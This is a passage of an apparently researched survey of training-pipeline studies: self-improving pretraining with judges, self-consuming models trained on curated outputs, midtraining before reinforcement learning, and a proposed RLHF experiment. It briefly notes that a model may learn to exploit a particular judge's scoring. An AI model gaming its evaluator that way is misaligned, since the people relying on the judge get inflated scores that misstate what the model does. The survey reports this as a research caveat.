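In the methods described so far, a developer finishes collecting the text before training on it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a post-trained model to intervene during pretraining. This project at Meta goes further than the tagged pretraining of Korbak, Shi and colleagues, which left the sentences unchanged.

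The method cuts each document into pieces of 128 tokens. At each step, the text so far is the context, and the model in training has to continue it. There are up to three sources of continuations:

- the original text
- a version rewritten by a post-trained model
- one or more attempts by the model in training

A post-trained judge compares the candidates, which are the original, the rewrite, and the model's own attempts. The main version then applies DPO, with the highest-scoring candidate as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected. Early in training the original or the rewrite usually scores highest, but the model's own attempts do so more often later.

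In the forum thread about the router, the context might include the question and the start of the insulting reply, and the rewriter would replace the rest with something civil. The model would then learn to recover from an abusive opening, which it couldn't practise if a filter deleted the whole thread.

Tan and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion weights. For the safety experiment, they continued its pretraining on web text selected for unsafe content. In the main run, the judge compared the original text with 16 attempts by the model, without any rewrites. The table's quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the new model's continuation to the original model's, so the original scores 50 by definition. The safety score is the average over five tests.

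| Model | Quality, ordinary text | Quality, unsafe text | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| More next-token training | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| With judge, 16 attempts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

A variant that used a rewrite and a single attempt by the model scored higher for quality on unsafe text (87.2) but lower on ordinary text (60.0).

In a similar experiment on factual accuracy, the average score rose to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training. Optimising for either safety or factual accuracy did not improve the other, so the model improved mainly on what the judge rewarded.

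The safety result is more convincing than the accuracy result. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the final models, but a smaller Llama model supplied the training scores in the main safety run. In the accuracy experiment, GPT-OSS-120B also supplied the training scores, so the model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same model from scratch. Replacing the original continuations with rewrites raised safety from 85.2 to 96.7, but raised quality only from 1.3 to 1.6. Letting a judge choose between the rewrite and the model's own attempt raised quality to 32.4. The starting safety score of 85.2 was higher than the original Llama model's 76.9, although the briefly trained model wrote far worse text. A model that writes badly can score well on safety because its text contains little that anyone could object to.

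To train the Llama judge, the researchers had another post-trained Llama model make good passages worse and label text as safe or unsafe. No people compared continuations in these experiments, so human preferences influenced the training indirectly, through whatever Meta's annotators had taught the Llama models. Post-training also made Llama refuse to rewrite unsafe passages until the researchers fine-tuned it for the task.

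Tan and colleagues envision a cycle in which each finished model helps pretrain the next. Their experiments cover one round of this cycle, using small models and existing judges.

### Repeated training on preferred outputs

Human preferences may also enter a later model's training data without anyone planning it. People ask a model for several outputs and publish the one they like, and a later crawl collects it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) documents this for images. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favourite, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged ones. The paper also cites evidence that LAION-5B, a large web image dataset, already contained generated pictures.

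The same route is plausible for chatbot text, but this is an inference from the image case. Web pages rarely show whether a model wrote the text or which other answers the person posting it rejected. If someone posts the best of several chatbot replies to the router question, the next model trained on that post is shaped by both the preferences in the chatbot's training and the person's choice of what to post.

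Ferbach and colleagues work out what happens when this goes on for many generations. In each round, the current model produces $K$ outputs, and a person picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the output's reward. The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs. As $K$ becomes very large, the new probabilities approach

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}$$

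This has the same form as the ideal RLHF solution with $\beta = 1$. Each round multiplies by $e^{r}$ again, so after $t$ rounds the total factor is $e^{tr}$. RLHF multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as one RLHF step with $\beta = 1/t$. This happens even if nobody trains a reward model or runs reinforcement learning.

The table shows the effect on the router replies with rewards of 2, 1 and −1. The left half gives their shares when each model trains only on selected outputs. The right half gives their shares when fresh human text with the original proportions makes up half of the training data in every round. "Variety" is the number of equally common replies that would be just as diverse.

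| Round | Selected only: good / middling / junk | Variety | Half human: good / middling / junk | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 50% / 30% | 2.8 | 20% / 50% / 30% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 50% / 46% / 4% | 2.3 | 35% / 48% / 17% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 75% / 25% / 0.3% | 1.8 | 43% / 41% / 16% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 99.99% / 0.01% / about 0 | 1.0 | 49% / 35% / 16% | 2.7 |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that without human text, the process loses variety until only the highest-scoring outputs remain, in the same relative proportions as in the first model. Two replies tied for the highest score would both survive, but a reply that people like very slightly less would eventually disappear.

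Selection is slower when people choose from only a few outputs. If they choose between two replies, the first round gives 30% good, 57% middling and 13% junk. The middling reply gains at first because it is often paired with an insult. When people choose from $K$ outputs, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of $K$ in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round it produced 50,000 pictures, and they kept 2,500. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, most of the pictures came to be aeroplanes. They then rewarded pictures that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the class. The class proportions still became less equal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The mix of subjects in text could shift in a similar way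 if people mostly repost answers that sound confident, since some subjects are easier to answer confidently than others.

The proof assumes that each new model learns the selected outputs perfectly and that people's tastes never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the second assumption, letting tastes shift along with the models' outputs. It identifies preference drift as a risk in addition to the loss of diversity. Its experiments include both images and text, though the text model is GPT-2, trained on news articles.

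### How much human text prevents collapse?

Mixing in human text works because it restores the replies that selection removes. In the right half of the table, each round starts with half the original share of every reply, so no reply can fall below that. The good reply still rises from 20% to 49%, and variety barely changes.

The same floor also keeps the insult in the mixture, where it levels off at 16%. Fresh human text preserves unusual writing whether it is valuable or worthless, unless somebody filters the text first. A developer who does so reintroduces preferences through the choice of what to keep.

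Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can drift from the human text. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of selected outputs to human text, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K - 1)\big) \qquad \text{if } \lambda < \frac{1}{K - 1}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution of the human text, which is also where the process starts. The condition means that selected outputs must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, which is under half when people choose between two outputs and under a quarter when they choose among four. It is sufficient but not necessary. The half-human example breaks it, because it assumes a very large $K$, and still settles down.

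Ferbach and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Bertrand and colleagues that training without any selection stays stable if synthetic data makes up less than a third of the total and the first model is good enough. They extend the proof to larger shares of synthetic data, provided that the best achievable model is close enough to the real data.

All these results assume that the human text really is human and that its distribution stays the same. A new web crawl may meet neither condition, since some of its pages could be unlabelled chatbot answers. Malicious selection also weakens the protection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found on CIFAR-10 that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when attackers did some of the selection.

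### Does collapse matter in practice?

Researchers use "model collapse" for two problems that need different remedies. A model can lose quality when it trains on its own mistakes and adds new ones. It can also lose variety, as Ferbach and colleagues describe, even while every individual output gets better.

Training a model on its own output can easily reduce its quality. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own continuations, one per context and without a judge, its quality score fell from 50 to 2 on ordinary text and to 0.2 on unsafe text. The model wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols. These were safe, so a safety test alone would have missed the failure.

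Meta ran into a milder version of this problem. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers did not help and could make it worse, although training the smaller models on the large model's answers improved them. Meta then ran the code and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them after seeing the error messages. With these checks, Meta could repeat the process over several rounds and improve the data each time.

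Lambert generalises from experience of this kind. He associates model collapse mostly with repetitive, unfiltered text from a single model, and thinks developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human data, using several models as sources, removing duplicates and filtering strictly. In his view, current evidence supports using synthetic data on a large scale.

His advice fits the failures at Meta, which were fixed with a judge or a program that ran the code. It is less reassuring about variety, because strict filtering causes the loss of variety in the theory of Ferbach and colleagues. Human data and a range of source models would counteract that loss only if the sources had different preferences. Several chat models that had all learned to favor the same long, agreeable style would make it worse.

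The theory doesn't show how fast this happens in real language models. Developers don't train each model solely on the previous model's preferred outputs, and they change the data, annotators and training methods between generations. Benchmarks with one right answer would also be slow to reveal a problem, since a model can lose most of its alternative phrasings and ideas without getting any answers wrong.

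## What research covers the whole pipeline, and what is missing?

Most of the experiments described so far change only one stage of training. A few research groups have controlled several stages, usually with small models and with problems whose answers a program can check. Their results show how much a later stage depends on an earlier one, but the text the groups varied was mostly clean.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

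Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data by using computer-generated arithmetic word problems. The number of operations set the difficulty, and the same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of these problems, then applied GRPO with 200,000 more problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

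In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within that range, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When GRPO used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, it also raised pass@128 on problems harder than those in pretraining, by up to 42%. This fits the earlier contrast between Chaudhry's strong base model and the weak early checkpoints of Bansal and colleagues.

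In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept GRPO the same but varied how often simple problems in an unfamiliar setting appeared in pretraining. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, GRPO failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting, even though half of the GRPO problems used it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore needed some pretraining on the setting, but a small amount was enough. If bad text works the same way, a filter that misses 1% of it may leave enough for later training to amplify, but these experiments contained only correct arithmetic.

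To compare midtraining with GRPO at equal cost, Zhang and colleagues converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

$$T_{\mathrm{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, $r = 6$ the number of answers per problem and $L = 2{,}048$ the length in tokens. One problem takes as much compute as ordinary training on about 20,500 tokens. With the same total compute, midtraining followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using 20% of the compute for GRPO gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% worked better on the hardest ones.

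### Midtraining in larger models

Larger models also depend on midtraining. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained seven open base models, with 3 to 24 billion weights, on about 27 billion more tokens of selected text each. After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the models averaged between 29 and 42 across six mathematics, code and science benchmarks, up from under 12 for the base models. Without midtraining, reinforcement learning improved most of the models much less and left their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, near zero.

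The midtraining data mattered more than the reinforcement learning data. When midtraining included science, scores on a set of expert-level science questions rose by 17 to 28 points during reinforcement learning. Changing the mix of reinforcement learning problems made a difference of less than 2 points.

Runwal and colleagues report that midtraining preserved general ability on average, but scores on some tests fell. For Granite 3.3, a model with 8 billion weights, the average score on six general tests rose from 66.2 to 66.5 after midtraining. A gain of 18 points on GSM8K offset losses of about 5 points each on TruthfulQA and two commonsense tests.

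*PRISM* could not vary pretraining, because the developers of the seven models had already finished it. It did filter midtraining data for quality, keeping only web pages that met a minimum grade and, in one set of coding solutions, only those a language model had approved. From one large chat dataset, Runwal and colleagues kept only conversations with GPT-4, because earlier work had found that this midtraining choice made later reinforcement learning more stable.

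*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model for this kind of selection. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems in up to 64 styles. A program discarded wrong answers, and a reward model picked the solution that best followed each style. Fine-tuning on one solution per problem lowered average pass@1 from 11.1% to 9.3%, and using 64 raised it only to 11.5%. The benefit became clear after GRPO, when pass@64 was 2 to 7 points higher than with GRPO alone, depending on the benchmark. RRV and colleagues call the fine-tuning midtraining, although their model had already been post-trained.

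### When better data should enter

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, mostly C4 web pages. They mixed in specialised data partway through and finished with SFT. In the largest model, a mix with 20% code lowered the post-SFT prediction loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888.

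Better web pages had no such effect. Liu and colleagues replaced 20% of the C4 text with pages from a more strictly filtered collection, starting about two-thirds of the way through pretraining. This changed the loss after SFT by at most 0.002 on any of four tasks. The result is evidence against a large benefit from general text quality, but the test was limited. The better pages made up only about 7% of all the training text, C4 had already been cleaned, and loss can miss differences in behaviour.

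The best proportion of code depended on when the code mix began. In tests on the two smallest models, a mix with 80% code gave the best results when it began early, but did much worse than a mix with 10% code when it began after 105 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that a higher proportion can't make up for a late start.

Runwal and colleagues tried three starting points for midtraining on a model with 3 billion weights and found an advantage in starting late. Starting after the final phase of pretraining gave a score of 23.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.4% and 10.0% for earlier starts. However, they acknowledge that the final checkpoint may have been a stronger model to begin with. The studies also measured different things on different data, so neither establishes a general rule about timing.

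### One training rule for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue that the stages need not be separate at all. Pretraining, midtraining and SFT all make given text more probable. One kind of reinforcement learning, called MaxRL, does the same with the model's own correct answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, and $\pi^+$ the distribution of its correct answers. The gradient of $\log p$ is then

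$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}} \nabla \pi(y) = \sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^+}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The last expression is the gradient of ordinary next-token training on correct answers. In practice, each correct answer has a weight of 1 divided by the share of answers that are correct. If two answers out of eight are correct, each has a weight of 4, and if only one is correct, it has a weight of 8. Wrong answers have no weight. For MaxRL, reinforcement learning is therefore a filter, as long as the answers keep coming from the current model.

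If all stages use one rule, developers can mix web text, worked solutions and new answers in any proportion. Song and colleagues tested this on a model with 124 million weights, using 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of solved puzzles. The staged version used these sources one after the other. The mixed version added solved puzzles to the last part of pretraining and to reinforcement learning.

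The best mixed schedules solved more puzzles in the end, including puzzles larger than any in training, though the staged version was more accurate at intermediate amounts of compute. Before reinforcement learning, the staged model used for comparison was also more accurate on the standard puzzles than every mixed one, so a developer choosing a model at that point would have passed over the ones that ended up solving more puzzles.

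The study is also relevant to InstructGPT's practice of reusing pretraining text during RLHF. When Song and colleagues added pretraining text to reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its ability to predict ordinary text but usually solved fewer puzzles. In a separate experiment on a model with 760 million weights, they mixed in midtraining text instead, and no KL penalty they tried matched the resulting combination of mathematical performance and retained knowledge. OpenAI had likewise found that a stronger KL penalty couldn't replace the pretraining text. Programs supplied the rewards in Song and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison with RLHF is indirect.

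### Theories of data quality

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, simplify the pipeline until they can solve it exactly. A very simple transformer sees examples of a linear relationship and has to work out the coefficients. If $V_0$ is its weight matrix after pretraining, the SFT solution closest to that starting point is

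$$V_* = -\eta\,\Omega\,\Phi^{+} + V_0\,\big(I - \Phi\Phi^{+}\big)$$

The matrix $\Omega$ holds the correct coefficients for the SFT prompts, $\Phi$ combines them with the inputs, $\Phi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Phi$, and $\eta$ is a constant. Multiplying by $\Phi\Phi^{+}$ keeps only the directions that the SFT prompts cover. SFT completely replaces the pretrained solution in those directions and leaves $V_0$ unchanged in all others. With 400 dimensions and 100 SFT prompts, at least 300 directions are unchanged from pretraining.

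Javanmard and colleagues' theory formalizes a suggestion by Tice and colleagues that safety training changed little in their experiments because its examples didn't resemble the test questions. The theory also shows how a large SFT set can do harm by overwriting directions the model had already learned correctly in pretraining. But "quality" in this theory means balance and difficulty, and none of the data is false or abusive. Javanmard and colleagues also represent reinforcement learning as training on final answers, without sampling or policy gradients, and they warn that this limits how far their results apply to RLHF.

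Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, study a narrower statistical question that involves no training stages, which is how much a good-or-bad label on each sample helps in estimating the distribution that produced the samples. Without labels, the error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. With perfectly consistent labels, it can shrink almost in proportion to $1/n$, so 100 times as much data reduces the error nearly 100-fold instead of tenfold. With noisy labels, the standard methods achieve only the slower rate. Human raters often disagree, so RLHF labels are unlikely to be consistent enough for the faster rate.

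### The evidence side by side

The table lists these studies alongside the main experiments from earlier sections. People or a language model can label the preference pairs used for DPO. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Last stage | Human comparisons | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Pretraining text reused in RLHF | Pretraining corpus | RLHF | Yes | 1.3 to 175 | Ratings, benchmarks |
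| Xing and colleagues, "Brain Rot" | Junk posts in further pretraining | Starting models, SFT data | SFT | No | 0.5 to 8 | Reasoning, long texts, safety |
| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining text about AI | SFT and DPO data | DPO | Preference pairs | 6.9 | Misaligned choices |
| Li and colleagues, 4chan posts | Toxic share of pretraining text | Amount of clean text | SFT, DPO or steering | Preference pairs | 1 | Toxicity |
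| Longpre and colleagues | Filters and age of pretraining text | Model, SFT tasks | SFT | No | 1.5 | Question answering, toxicity |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering of biology text | Model, amount of training | Fine-tuning attacks | No | 6.9 | Dangerous knowledge |
| Baines and colleagues | Midtraining documents, post-training examples | Invented task | SFT or GRPO | No | Up to 110 | Choices between motives |
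| Chaudhry | Training method, prompts | Base model | RLVR or rejection sampling | No | 4 | Accuracy on number problems |
| Bansal and colleagues | Amount and mix of pretraining | Post-training recipes | SFT or RLVR | No | 1 and 4 | Mathematics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data at all stages | Type of problem | RLVR | No | 0.1 | Arithmetic |
| Runwal and colleagues | Midtraining and reinforcement learning data | Base models | RLVR | No | 3 to 24 | Mathematics, code, science |
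| RRV and colleagues | Variety of solutions before GRPO | Starting model, GRPO | RLVR | No | 3 | Mathematics |
| Liu and colleagues | Type, share and timing of midtraining data | C4 text, SFT tasks | SFT | No | 0.07 to 1 | Prediction loss |
| Song and colleagues | Order and mix of data | Main text sources | RLVR | No | 0.12 and 0.76 | Puzzles, mathematics, code |
| Javanmard and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training data | Linear task | SFT or simplified reinforcement learning | No | Theory and GPT-2 | Prediction error |

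None of the experiments here adds or removes bad pretraining text and then applies RLHF. InstructGPT is the only one that uses RLHF with human comparisons, and all versions of each InstructGPT model started from the same pretraining. The experiments that add or remove bad text end with SFT, DPO, steering or fine-tuning attacks. Those that combine several stages with reinforcement learning use rewards computed by programs.

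Two searches of preprints from 2025 onwards also found no study that trained models from scratch with different shares of low-quality text and then put them through RLHF. *Alignment Pretraining*, whose training ended with DPO, was the closest match. These limited searches can't rule out older work or unpublished experiments inside companies.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions, as Miyashita did, doesn't fill the gap, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining.

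### Why the experiment is hard

Pretraining is expensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens takes about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need around 16,000 hours. Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 per model. At that price, three training runs on each of two corpora would cost about $210,000.

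Human comparisons can cost more than that. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert describes a smaller contract for about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. He expects buyers to reject a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Many new teams avoid the expense by using a language model's judgements or a ready-made reward model, which may explain why so few of the studies in the table use human comparisons.

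Published data is only a partial substitute. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project. Default contracts with data suppliers often forbid publishing the data. Preference data also works best when people compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so old comparisons of other models' answers are less useful.

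The pretraining text behind many models is secret as well. Zhang and colleagues used synthetic problems because otherwise they couldn't know what a base model had already learned. But Olmo 3's pretraining data is public, and *EvoLM* (2025) provides more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion weights and the data for every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Researchers could add RLHF to these models, but they would still have to pretrain new ones to test a different share of bad text.

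Tracing an answer back to particular documents could in principle avoid retraining. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because the model generates its own training examples. A document that slightly changes the base model also changes the answers the model later generates, their scores and all the updates that follow. *RL-IF* (2026) develops a way to trace influence during reinforcement learning. One of its experiments trains GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, to continue text without hate speech, using a classifier's score as the reward. The method covers influence within the reinforcement learning stage, but tracing the insulting forum post would also require following its influence through pretraining and SFT.

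### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing experiment would compare two pretraining corpora and two kinds of post-training. The mixed corpus would contain a known share of one kind of bad text, for example 10% abusive forum posts. The clean corpus would replace these with civil posts on the same subjects, keeping the amount and style of text the same, unlike in the 4chan experiment. Both pretrained models would go through the same SFT, and a copy of each would then go through RLHF.

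In the RLHF stage, the two models would write different answers for people to compare, so if each had its own reward model, any difference in the results could come from the comparisons. One solution is to have people judge answers from both models without knowing which wrote them, then train a single reward model on all the judgements. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on the preferred answers alone would show whether any effect came from reinforcement learning or from the extra human data.

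The table gives invented results for the share of insulting replies. In the second row, RLHF cuts the odds of an insult by a factor of 20 in both models, as in the worked example with $\beta = 1$.

| Pattern | Clean, SFT only | Mixed, SFT only | Clean, RLHF | Mixed, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference disappears | 10% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Equal suppression | 10% | 30% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| No correction | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
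| Reversal | 10% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

If RLHF suppressed insults equally in both models, it would make them rarer without reducing the relative effect of the corpus. The odds of an insult would still be 3.9 times as high in the mixed model as in the clean one, the same as before RLHF. But the gap between the models would shrink from 20 percentage points to 1.5, which could easily be misread as RLHF removing more than 90% of the effect of the bad text. Researchers would therefore need to compare odds as well as percentages, and collect enough answers to measure rare insults.

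If the difference between the clean and mixed models disappeared, the bad text might have lost its influence, or the test might be too easy to reveal it. The definition of unlearning requires a comparison with a model retrained without the unwanted data, which here is the clean model. If RLHF had removed the text's influence, the two models should also match under harder tests, such as fine-tuning both on a few insults. If the mixed model became insulting faster, RLHF had only suppressed the behaviour.

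RLHF probably corrects the effects of insults in the training data, because raters notice insults at once, but it may not correct the effects of false claims that raters don't check. If it doesn't, filtering would be the better remedy. Bad text could instead make the model easier to correct, as happened with DPO in the 4chan experiment, and deleting that kind of text beforehand would then be a mistake. The answer could differ between toxic, trivial and false text, so each would need its own pair of corpora. The tests should also cover reasoning and knowledge, because a model can become polite without recovering a lost skill.

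This design would test what RLHF does to one model. To test whether RLHF also reshapes the next model, researchers could use the reward model to filter the mixed corpus and pretrain a third model on what remains. Comparing this third model with one trained on an equally large random sample of the mixed corpus would show what the human preferences contributed before any RLHF.
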